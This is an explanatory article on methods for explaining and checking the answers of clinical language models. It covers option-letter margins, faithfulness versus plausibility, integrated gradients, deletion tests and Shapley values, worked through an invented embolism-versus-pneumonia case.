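# Explaining the answers of clinical language models, and checking the explanations

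## What it means to explain a clinical model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on very large collections of text and usually train it further to follow instructions. Such models answer medical questions, suggest diagnoses, and give reasons when asked. Researchers mostly test their medical ability with multiple-choice questions, such as those in MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A score on such a test shows how many answers were right but not how the model reached them. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, found that evaluations tend not to go beyond this score.

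Explaining a model's answer means stating why the model gave it. A clinician may want an explanation before acting on a suggestion, and a developer may want one to find faults. There may also be a legal reason to provide one. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, describe growing agreement that, under European data protection law and national health law, clinicians must understand the medical factors behind a model's output, even when that output is only a recommendation. Other researchers dispute whether medicine should demand explanations at all. Any explanation starts from the answer itself, which in a multiple-choice test is a single letter.

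### From the question to the option letter

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_u)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. To write a sentence, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

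A multiple-choice question takes only one round to answer. The tester gives the model a list of the patient's findings and a lettered list of candidate diagnoses, and asks for the letter alone. The tester then reads the probability of each option letter as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, use the same probabilities to measure how strongly a model favours one candidate. They take the logarithm of each letter's probability and compute a diagnostic margin:

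margin for d = log p(d) − log p(strongest competitor of d)

The margin is positive when the model ranks diagnosis d first and negative when another candidate is ahead. If the letter for one diagnosis has probability 0.80 and its nearest rival has 0.05, the margin is the natural logarithm of 16, or about 2.8. The margin is more informative than the letter alone because an explainer can use it to detect that a finding strengthens or weakens a diagnosis, even when the answer stays the same.

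Liao and colleagues stress that a margin is a preference within one prompt, not a calibrated probability of disease, so a margin of 2.8 does not mean that 94 in 100 patients with these findings have the condition. Some models also favour a particular letter or position in the list, which can distort the margin, so Liao and colleagues repeat their scoring with the candidates in other orders.

The margin also doesn't show how much of the total probability the two letters hold. Both probabilities share the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so the margin depends only on the two logits. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.005 give the same 2.8 as 0.80 and 0.05, although in the first case more than 91% of the probability lies on other tokens. The model may then be about to write a sentence instead of a letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output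 Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that reading the answer from the first token can fail. The most likely first token may not be an option letter, as when the reply opens with "I believe". Or it may match an option letter without being an answer, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

The errors can be large. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token choices with the answers that models went on to write, and found that the two disagreed in more than 60% of cases at worst. Cappelletti and colleagues corrected many of the errors by starting the model's reply with a short phrase, such as "The correct option is:", so that a letter is the natural continuation. This raised the measured accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, from 33.9% to 72.1% without retraining. It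 takes little work to add up the probability on the option letters and compare the first-token choices with a sample of written replies. An explainer who skips these checks may explain a letter that the model was never going to give as its answer.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers; they come from no patient and no model. A patient arrives short of breath. The prompt offers two diagnoses, pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lung) and pneumonia. There are three findings, each treated as one evidence unit, meaning a single piece of input that the tester can show or hide:

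- A: pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain that worsens on breathing in
- B: swelling of one leg, which can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein
- C: no fever

Here the letters stand for findings, not answer options. Three findings give eight possible selections, and the tester scores the model once on each.

| Findings shown | Margin for embolism | Answer the model favours |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1.2 | pneumonia, 3.3 times as probable |
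| A | −0.6 | pneumonia, 1.8 times |
| B | 0.6 | embolism, 1.8 times |
| C | −1.0 | pneumonia, 2.7 times |
| A and B | 2.4 | embolism, 11 times |
| A and C | −0.2 | pneumonia, 1.2 times |
| B and C | 0.8 | embolism, 2.2 times |
| A, B and C | 2.8 | embolism, 16 times |

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the margin gives the ratio of the two letters' probabilities. In the last row, e^2.8 is about 16, so the model gives the letter for embolism about 16 times the probability of the letter for pneumonia. A negative margin means the letter for pneumonia is more probable.

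The row with no findings is the baseline, the input that represents "no information". In practice, it is seldom empty. Liao and colleagues' prompts keep the patient's age and sex, and the list of candidates is always present, so a model can favour pneumonia before any findings are added. Adding all three findings raises the margin by 4.0, from −1.2 to 2.8, and an attribution method has to divide that rise among them.

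How much a finding contributes depends on which other findings are present, so a single subtraction is not enough to measure it. In the table, chest pain raises the margin by 0.6 when it is the only finding, and by 1.8 (from 0.6 to 2.4) when the swollen leg is already included.

Hiding a finding is also different from denying it. Removing C leaves the prompt with no information about temperature; it does not tell the model that the patient has a fever. Liao and colleagues make the same point about "no chest pain", and test a variant in which the prompt lists the hidden item as "not specified". Changing part of the input and checking whether the answer changes is called a perturbation test.

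### What the explainer can get at

The explanations someone can produce depend on how much of the model they can access. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for explaining language models, sorts methods by whether they need only the output text, the probabilities of output tokens, or the model's internals.

Open weights give the most access because the developer has published the model's parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run the model and inspect every intermediate number, including attention scores, the weights the model uses to combine information from different tokens. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the margin changes when an input value changes slightly. The integrated gradients method adds up these gradients along a path from the baseline to the full input.

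Computing the whole table above requires no gradients, only the log-probabilities of two option letters for each of eight prompts. The number of prompts doubles with each added finding, however, so the eight evidence units that Liao and colleagues select from each case in one of their datasets require 256. Log-probabilities can also mislead when answers are longer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that when a changed prompt leads the model to express the same idea in other words, the score of the original wording drops sharply, and the method treats the paraphrase as a change in meaning. Scoring a single option letter avoids most of this problem.

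With text-only access, the explainer can still hide findings and compare the replies, or ask the model for reasons, but it has to estimate probabilities from repeated replies. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token appears. The resulting estimates are imprecise. Suppose that 100 replies to the full invented case contain 94 for embolism and 6 for pneumonia. The estimated margin is ln(94/6), about 2.75, with a standard error of about 0.42. The finding "no fever" moves the margin from 2.4 to 2.8, a change too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take roughly 1,850 replies for that one prompt.

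This limit matters because the strongest commercial models give outsiders little besides text. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers should drop requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not support. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects it too, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Some smaller models in the family accept the setting, but an explanation based on their log-probabilities then describes how they answer without their usual reasoning. Outsiders also cannot read the reasoning itself, since OpenAI returns at most a summary, and Anthropic's documentation describes the visible thinking text of its Claude models as a summary too, never the raw chain of thought.

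Liao and colleagues audited five open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. The largest commercial models may or may not use evidence in the same way, and outsiders would mostly have to find out by sampling their outputs.

### Three kinds of explanation

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a particular output, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the model's inner workings. A clinician who asks why the model answered "embolism" for this patient wants a local explanation. Three forms of local explanation are common in medicine.

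An attribution is a set of numbers for how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. The parts may be tokens, words, sentences or whole findings. Wei and colleagues do not count tokens as interpretable units, since tokens often carry no meaning alone, and a clinician could hardly use a score for half of the word "pleuritic". For the invented case, an attribution would be three numbers, one for each finding.

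An evidence weight measures how strongly a finding supports one diagnosis over another. The weight depends on which two diagnoses are compared. For example, swelling of one leg may favour embolism over pneumonia but not help distinguish embolism from a clot confined to the leg. A weight calculated from patient data describes the disease, and it describes the model only if the model gives the finding that weight.

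A rationale is a set of reasons that the model writes in ordinary language. Researchers call it chain-of-thought when the model writes it step by step before the final answer. Rationales are the easiest explanations to read and to obtain, since they require only text. But the model produces them by next-token prediction, like all its output, and nothing in that process guarantees that a sentence such as "I chose embolism because of the leg" describes how the model reached its answer.

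### Five questions to keep apart

Anyone judging such an explanation faces five questions, and each calls for a comparison with something different.

| Question | What to compare with |
|---|---|
| Is the answer correct? | the patient's actual diagnosis, or the answer key |
| Is the explanation plausible? | the judgement of a knowledgeable reader |
| Is it grounded? | the patient record or the cited source |
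| Is it faithful? | the model's behaviour, above all when the input changes |
| Is it useful? | how well people do their task with it and without it |

The distinction readers most easily miss is between plausible and faithful explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example is a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to write its own. This component learns to write what people find convincing, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, because the reader believes it.

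The invented case shows that a model can give a correct answer with a plausible but unfaithful rationale. Suppose the patient does have an embolism, and the model answers "embolism" and gives the rationale that sharp pain on breathing, without fever, suggests a clot rather than an infection. The answer is correct, both findings are in the record, and many clinicians would accept the reasoning. But in the table, the margin for those two findings alone is −0.2, so without the swollen leg the model would have answered "pneumonia". The rationale is unfaithful because it omits the swollen leg, the finding that changed the answer.

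Now take another patient with the same three findings, whose leg is swollen from an old knee injury and who turns out to have pneumonia. The prompt is identical, so the margin is again 2.8 and the answer is wrong. This time the rationale reads: one leg is swollen, and without that sign pneumonia would be more likely. That is faithful, since the margin does fall from 2.8 to −0.2 when the swelling is hidden. A clinician who knows about the knee can see at once which part of the answer to discount. (Both comparisons assume that the model uses the findings in the same way when it also writes out reasons, which a real test would have to confirm.)

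Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Asking clinicians whether a rationale is good, or comparing it with one written by experts, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Wrong answers need faithful explanations as much as right ones do, and comparing an explanation with the correct reasoning again rewards plausibility.

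An explanation can help users without showing how the model reached its answer. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, which look more convincing, and would make better decisions.

A test of faithfulness must be one that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition of any such check, and cites a 2018 result that an explanation method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same when the model's weights are randomised. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, so they propose measuring faithfulness by degrees. In the invented case, a rationale that names the pain and the swelling but doesn't mention the absence of fever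 is slightly incomplete, because the fever entry shifts the final margin by only 0.4. A rationale that leaves out the swelling is much less complete, because that entry shifts the margin by 3.0.

Groundedness causes trouble mainly because it is often called "faithfulness". Many medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the results. Studies of these systems often use "faithfulness" to mean that the documents support the text. Mesinovic and colleagues similarly describe a "faithfulness metric" that would test whether a model's explanation for recommending a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. Such agreement is worth checking, but it does not show what led the model to recommend the drug. A model might pick the drug because it was first in the list of options and then cite the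 guideline correctly. An explanation can also be faithful but ungrounded, as when a model invents a recent long flight while reasoning, answers "embolism" because of it, and mentions the flight in its rationale.

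## Scoring each word with integrated gradients

With open weights, an explainer can use integrated gradients to divide the 4.0 rise in the invented case's margin among the three findings. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method for neural networks in general in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), and tried it on models for images, text and chemistry. On text, it scores every token, and the explainer can add up the token scores in each finding to get a score for the whole finding.

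### The procedure

The explainer first chooses one number to explain. For a diagnosis, the margin, which is the log-odds of one answer against another, is usually best. A positive score means that a word favours the first diagnosis over the second. A probability is a worse target because it barely changes once the model is confident. At a probability of 0.94, a small change in the log-odds changes the probability by only about 0.06 times as much. With three or more candidates, the explainer should also fix the competitor in advance. Otherwise, the strongest competitor may differ between the baseline and the full prompt, and the scores would mix two comparisons.

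To compare every pair of answer options, one can score each option separately. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models, for example, uses a simpler gradient method to score each token of a question against the log-probability of each answer option. Subtracting one option's scores from another's gives the scores for the log-odds between the two.

Next comes the baseline. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the baseline is a set of lists of the same size, for example all zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, changing all the embeddings together, and measures the gradient along the way. For the i-th number in the input, the score is:

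IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the chosen output, x is the real input, and x′ is the baseline. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full input. In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a limited number of points, called steps.

Adding the scores of all the numbers in an embedding gives the score of the token. Tokens add up to words, and words to findings. None of this adding changes the total, which has a known value:

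Σ IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

This property, called completeness, provides a check on the calculation. In the invented case, the scores must add up to 4.0. If they add up to 3.8, the approximation error is 0.2/4.0, or 5%, and the explainer should use more steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of steps at 20 to 300. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, measured the error for 50 to 1,000 steps on a model that rates how goal-directed a text is. The error fell little beyond about 300 steps. Their other quality measures, which track how the output changes when high-scoring words are deleted, hardly changed above 50 steps, so a good result on a deletion test doesn't show that the integral is accurate.

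Checking completeness tests the arithmetic but not the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight-line path always gives equal scores to two inputs that are interchangeable and have equal values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Even with such a proof, the explainer still has to choose the baseline.

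### Two small examples

Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable to show why the gradient at the input is not enough:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays flat after that. When x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1. Only x could have caused this change, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so someone using the plain gradient would conclude that x had no effect.

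Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance travelled, 2 − 0, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output. A clinical model can behave the same way when a case contains more evidence than the model needs. A small change to any one finding then leaves the answer unchanged, even though the findings together decided it.

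The other example has two inputs that matter only together:

F = x₁ × x₂, at the input (1, 1)

With the baseline (0, 0), both inputs grow from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradient for each input is the current value of the other, which averages 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. With the baseline (0, 1), x₂ stays at 1 along the whole path. The gradient for x₁ is therefore always 1, so x₁ scores 1, while x₂ scores 0 because it doesn't change from its baseline value.

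Both sets of scores add up to 1, the true change in output, and both are correct. They answer different questions, and the explainer can't use completeness to choose which question to ask.

### Choosing a baseline for clinical text

Any part of the prompt that is the same in the baseline scores 0, like x₂ in the last example. This is useful for the instructions, the list of candidate diagnoses and the patient's age and sex. If the baseline keeps these and blanks only the findings, the whole change of 4.0 is divided among the findings. If the baseline blanks everything, it no longer contains a question, and much of the change may come from restoring the question. Age scores 0 with the first baseline because it is held fixed, whereas a 0 with the second would mean that restoring age made no net contribution to the change.

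The explainer can blank a word with padding tokens (filler that brings texts to equal length), mask tokens (placeholders that some models learn to fill in during training), zeros, or the average embedding. Aghababaei and colleagues compared all four. Mask tokens did worst on their deletion tests but best on approximation error, while zeros were among the best on both. The model's output on the padding and average baselines also depended on the length of the text. The researchers chose zeros with 300 steps, but their model is small and only scores text, so the ranking may not carry over to a large generative model.

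Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero. Log-odds of zero mean that the model favours neither diagnosis. The baseline in the invented case gives −1.2, so the model leans towards pneumonia even there. An explainer should report that figure next to the scores instead of searching for a baseline that removes it, because the lean is part of how the model answers.

The path between the baseline and the prompt causes a separate problem, because halfway along it each embedding is a blend of a word and a blank, which no real text contains. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a gradient taken at the real input with a version integrated along the path. In the example shown, the integrated version gave far too much weight to early words and obscured the decisive one, "Columbia". Gradients near the baseline, where the input looked least like text, were large and dominated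 the total. The comparison used the size of each token's scores instead of their signed sum, so it did not test the exact procedure above. It is still a reason to check where on the path the scores come from.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by training the model on text with masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to restore masked tokens, so it has already seen missing words in training. But most clinical explainers have to work with a model that someone else trained.

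Negated findings need the most care. If the model reacts to "no" (x₁) and "fever" (x₂) only when they appear together, a baseline that blanks both words splits the score equally between them. A baseline that blanks only "no" gives that word the whole score. It also changes the comparison, because the baseline now means that the patient has a fever, instead of leaving the finding out.

Sequential integrated gradients, a variant of the method, makes this mistake easy to make because it uses a separate baseline for each word, with only that word blanked. In the product example, it gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output changed by only 1. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the variant took about ten times as long as the standard method and improved the results only on very short texts.

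Even with a standard baseline, they found that "not" often gets most of the score in a phrase like "not lazy". They solved this by adding up the scores of grammatically linked words. The explainer can do the same in a clinical prompt by scoring "no fever" as one evidence unit. To make the display easier to read, they also set to zero any score that pointed against the overall result and hid scores below the average. These steps would do harm in a clinical case, where the scores that point against the result are the evidence against the diagnosis.

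### Gradient scores on medical text

In *Using LLMs to label medical papers according to the CIViC evidence model*, Hisch and Wang (2024) used integrated gradients to look for the causes of a classifier's errors. They trained six BERT-type models, which classify text instead of writing it, on 3,369 abstracts about cancer treatment. The models had to predict each paper's level of evidence, from A (proven in patients) to E (indirect). The best model's weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 82.5%.

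Hisch and Wang then read the highest-scoring tokens for 20 test abstracts, four from each level. In an abstract that a model correctly labelled A, the phrase "phase 3 trial" scored highly. For level D, which covers animal and laboratory studies, the top tokens included "mice" and "cell". These scores are plausible, but they may not be faithful to how the model chose its label.

The errors were more informative. "Mice" also scored highly in abstracts from level E, most of which the models labelled wrongly, and Hisch and Wang suspect that the word caused the errors. Deleting it and rerunning the models would test that directly. In another abstract, a model trained on medical papers gave a high score to "randomized" and chose the correct label, A. Standard BERT, which splits the word into several tokens, chose the wrong label. Hisch and Wang present this as a benefit of a medical vocabulary,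 but the two models also learned from different texts, and the scores can't show whether the vocabulary or the training text made the difference. The scores also can't reveal evidence that is missing from an abstract. One paper was labelled D because of a mouse experiment that its abstract never mentions.

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) published maps that look similar but use gradient × activation instead of integrated gradients. They asked four open-weight models whether patients had a high or low risk of diabetes, then scored each token by multiplying its activation (the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer) by the gradient of the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW". This method needs no baseline and only one gradient calculation. But it measures the slope only at the real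 input, so it can miss a finding just as the plain gradient missed x in the first example, and its scores don't have to add up to the change in output.

The maps cover one patient and one model, Llama-3.1-70B. In the first layer, the high-scoring tokens included "glucose", "pregnancies" and "148", the patient's glucose reading. When the prompt also stated that a missed case and a false alarm were equally costly, "148" and "diabetes" shifted from favouring "HIGH" towards "LOW". Liu and colleagues call the comparison illustrative. In the last layer, almost no token had a noticeable score. This is expected because the model computes its answer at the final position in the prompt, and by then it has moved the relevant information there.

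Attribution methods can also score features inside the model. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, studied a ModernBERT classifier that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls, using text generated from their test results and scans. It was right 72% of the time. A single number in a layer often responds to several unrelated concepts, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

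They applied six attribution methods to the classifier's last layer, with and without the autoencoder. One was layer integrated gradients, which applies the same formula to a layer's activations instead of the word embeddings. To score a word, they multiplied each feature's score by the rate at which the word changes that feature, and added the results. If two features score 0.6 and 0.2, and a word raises the first at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the second at a rate of 1, the word scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Because this last step uses the plain gradient at the real input, the word scores need not be complete even if the feature scores are.

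Mamalakis and colleagues judged the scores mainly by stability, meaning how little they change when the input changes slightly. For integrated gradients, the autoencoder left the two stability measures almost unchanged, at about 5.6 and 16.9, although the paper also reports a statistically significant improvement. The large gains came from an additional network trained to combine the six methods. With the autoencoder, this network cut the first measure from 5.1 to 1.6 for the Alzheimer's group. But it was trained partly for stability, and stable scores can still be wrong, as when a method gives every patient the same scores.

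### Testing the scores by deletion

A deletion test hides the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the output moves. Researchers call this measure comprehensiveness, and a large change is good. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only the highest-scoring parts, and a small change is good. The invented case includes all the margins needed to test three attributions that each rank a different finding first.

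| Finding ranked first | Margin with it hidden | Fall from 2.8 | Margin with it alone | Gap to 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swelling of one leg | −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| pleuritic chest pain | 0.8 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| no fever | 2.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 3.8 |

The attribution that ranks the swelling first scores better on both measures. Real tests are seldom this clear, because a prompt with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as their reason for relying on mathematical properties instead of deletion tests. When the output fell after a deletion, they could not tell whether the deleted part mattered, the model handled the altered input badly, or the attribution was wrong. Removing a whole finding from a list leaves a more natural prompt than blanking out scattered words.

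Some researchers use a softer test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this test unfairly favors methods with higher scores overall, because they keep more words and a model that sees more of the text gives an output closer to the original. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089.

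Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the words. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.36. Both rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 2.1 words on average and the second keeps 1.53. Squaring the first method's scores gives the second's, so after the correction the two methods get the same result, as they should.

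With the correction, integrated gradients beat random scores on average sufficiency for both models that Huang and Chan tested. On comprehensiveness, it scored higher than random on one model, 0.864 to 0.779, and tied on the other at 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan used 16 steps for integrated gradients, below the range that Sundararajan and colleagues give, so numerical error could explain part of its weakness. Hiding the same number of findings for each method avoids the original fault when comparing attributions of a clinical case.

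Medical images allow a stricter test, because an editing model can replace part of a picture with realistic tissue. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, started from X-rays on which experts had marked a finding. They kept a case only if a model answered it correctly, editing the finding out of the marked region reversed the answer, and editing the rest of the image did not. They then tested whether 11 attribution methods could locate that region.

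None of the methods reliably picked out the regions that experts had marked. Overlap was measured as the area shared by the method's region and the experts' region, divided by the total area the two cover. Integrated gradients averaged 9% to 13% on three datasets when the models answered directly. More than one method scored higher by marking far too large an area. On one dataset, a method that combines gradients with attention covered 99.9% of the expert regions, but its overlap was only 39% because most of what it marked lay outside them. Xiong and colleagues got the best overlap on all three datasets, between 15% and 54%, by hiding whole anatomical structures, such as a lung or the outline of the heart, and measuring the change in the output. The equivalent for text is to hide whole findings and measure the same change.

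### When the model writes more than one token

An answer that is a single option letter has one set of scores, but if the model writes a paragraph before answering, each token has its own set. Later tokens depend on the earlier ones as well as on the prompt. For example, if the model writes "these are signs of a clot" and then "embolism", most of the score for "embolism" may go to the sentence just before it, which is accurate but gives a clinician no information about the patient.

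The common solution is to compute scores for each output token of interest, discard the scores assigned to generated tokens, and add up the rest. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this omits any influence the prompt had through the model's earlier output. Their method, CAGE, includes this indirect influence. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the others so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each route from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

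In another example with invented numbers, "embolism" draws 0.3 of its influence from "no fever" and 0.7 from the generated sentence, which in turn draws 0.9 from the swollen leg and 0.1 from the chest pain. The common solution gives a score only to "no fever", 0.3. Tracing the influence back through the generated sentence gives the leg 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, the pain 0.07 and "no fever" 0.30.

Walker and Ewetz tested this by blanking sentences in the prompt in order of their scores and tracking the probability of the original output. A faster fall gives a lower result, which is better. Following the routes helped in every comparison. With integrated gradients on long, multi-step questions, it improved the result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.474 to 0.412. But scoring each sentence by blanking it gave 0.341 even without the routes. The choice of scoring method mattered more than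 the routes, although the test favors blanking because it blanks sentences in the same way.

Another drawback of CAGE for diagnosis is that setting negative scores to zero removes any finding that counted against embolism from the explanation. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead applies integrated gradients to the reasoning text itself, with a padding baseline, and groups the tokens into segments. It gives each segment one number for the strength of its scores, ignoring their sign, and another for how consistently they share the same sign. The first number ignores the sign because a step with a negative score may be a wrong turn that the model needed to reach the right answer.

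All of these methods hold the generated text fixed while they compute the scores. The model might have written an entirely different paragraph if the prompt hadn't mentioned the swollen leg, and the only way to find out is to remove that finding and run the model again.

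## Dividing the answer among the findings with Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values also divide the 4.0 rise among the chest pain (A), the swollen leg (B) and the absence of fever (C), but they need no gradients, only the eight margins in the table for the invented case. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in game theory in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the findings and the payoff is the rise in the margin.

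### Averaging over every order

Suppose a tester adds the findings to the prompt one at a time and notes how much each one raises the margin. That amount depends on what the prompt already contains, so a finding's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the margin over all possible orders.

| Order of adding | Chest pain (A) | Swollen leg (B) | No fever (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
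| A, C, B | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **1.3** | **2.4** | **0.3** |

Every row adds up to 4.0, so the averages do too. The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the margin when the prompt contains the findings in S, n is the number of findings, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out finding i. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i. For chest pain, the sum is 0.6/3 + 1.8/6 + 0.8/6 + 2.0/3 = 1.3.

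*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies the method to models that read images and text, lists four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the total change, like completeness in integrated gradients. Symmetry means that two findings with the same effect in every context get the same score. The null-player property means that a finding that never changes the margin scores 0. Linearity means that a finding's score for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its scores for each. These properties determine the scores once the eight margins are known, but they don't determine what counts as a finding or how to hide one.

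### Leave-one-out scores

A method that needs less computation uses only the falls in the margin from the deletion test, which hid one finding at a time. The margin fell by 2.0 for the chest pain, 3.0 for the leg and 0.4 for the absence of fever. These leave-one-out scores add up to 5.4, although the margin rose by only 4.0.

Most of the excess comes from the pain and the leg, which together raise the margin by 1.2 more than the sum of their separate effects. Hiding either one removes the whole 1.2, so leave-one-out includes it in both scores. The pain and the absence of fever have a joint effect of 0.2, which leave-one-out also counts twice. The Shapley value splits each joint effect equally between the two findings, so the pain gets 0.6 for its effect alone, 0.6 from its joint effect with the leg and 0.1 from its joint effect with the absence of fever.

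When findings overlap, leave-one-out scores are too low instead. Suppose a prompt lists both "swelling of one leg" and "left calf larger than right". Either one alone raises the margin by 2, adding the other changes nothing, and an unrelated third finding adds 0.5. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the leg findings did not matter. The Shapley values are 1, 1 and 0.5.

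Leave-one-out is still the right method for a clinician who doubts a single entry, because a Shapley value is a share of the total and doesn't predict what happens when one finding is removed from the full case. For the patient whose leg was swollen from an old knee injury, the margin without the swelling is −0.2, and the model favors pneumonia. Subtracting the swelling's Shapley value from the full margin gives 2.8 − 2.4 = 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that the model still favors embolism.

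### Units, removal and sampling

The exact calculation requires the margin for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n units, so treating each word of a 40-word case as a unit would take about a trillion prompts. Using sentences would take fewer, but a sentence such as "sharp chest pain, no fever" may contain one finding that raises the margin and another that lowers it, and a single score would hide this. Whole findings are usually the best units for a diagnosis, though someone has to divide the text into them.

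The choice of units can also change the scores. If three findings raise the margin by 1 only when all three are present, each scores 1/3. If the explainer merges two of them into one unit, that unit scores 1/2 instead of 2/3, the sum of their separate scores.

For longer texts, the toolkit that Wei and colleagues describe can score whole sentences first, then split only the important ones into smaller units and score the text again. Suppose a case has eight sentences of four phrases each. Scoring every phrase exactly would take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, prompts. Scoring the sentences takes 256. Splitting one sentence into its phrases then gives 11 units, which take another 2,048 prompts to score.

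The explainer must also choose how to hide a unit. Options include deleting it, masking it, and replacing it with "not specified". The last option keeps the layout but signals to the model that the item exists and that nobody recorded it.

This choice can matter a lot. On 200 cases, Liao and colleagues hid findings either by deleting them or by marking them "not specified", then counted the combinations of findings that their rules flagged as suspicious. For the model Qwen, the count per case barely changed, from 2.38 with deletion to 2.17 with "not specified". For BioMistral, it fell from 1.38 to 0.15, so about nine in ten of the flags depended on how the findings were hidden. An explainer can compute the scores both ways and treat any large difference as uncertainty.

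With more than about ten units, the explainer usually has to estimate the values from a sample, and SHAP is a family of methods for doing this. One approach averages each finding's contribution over random orders. For 20 findings, 100 random orders need at most 1,902 prompts, while the exact calculation needs more than a million. The scores still add up to the total change, because the contributions in each order do, but the individual scores are less certain. In the table above, the contribution of chest pain has a standard deviation of 0.64 across the orders, so an average over 100 random orders would have a standard error of about 0.06.

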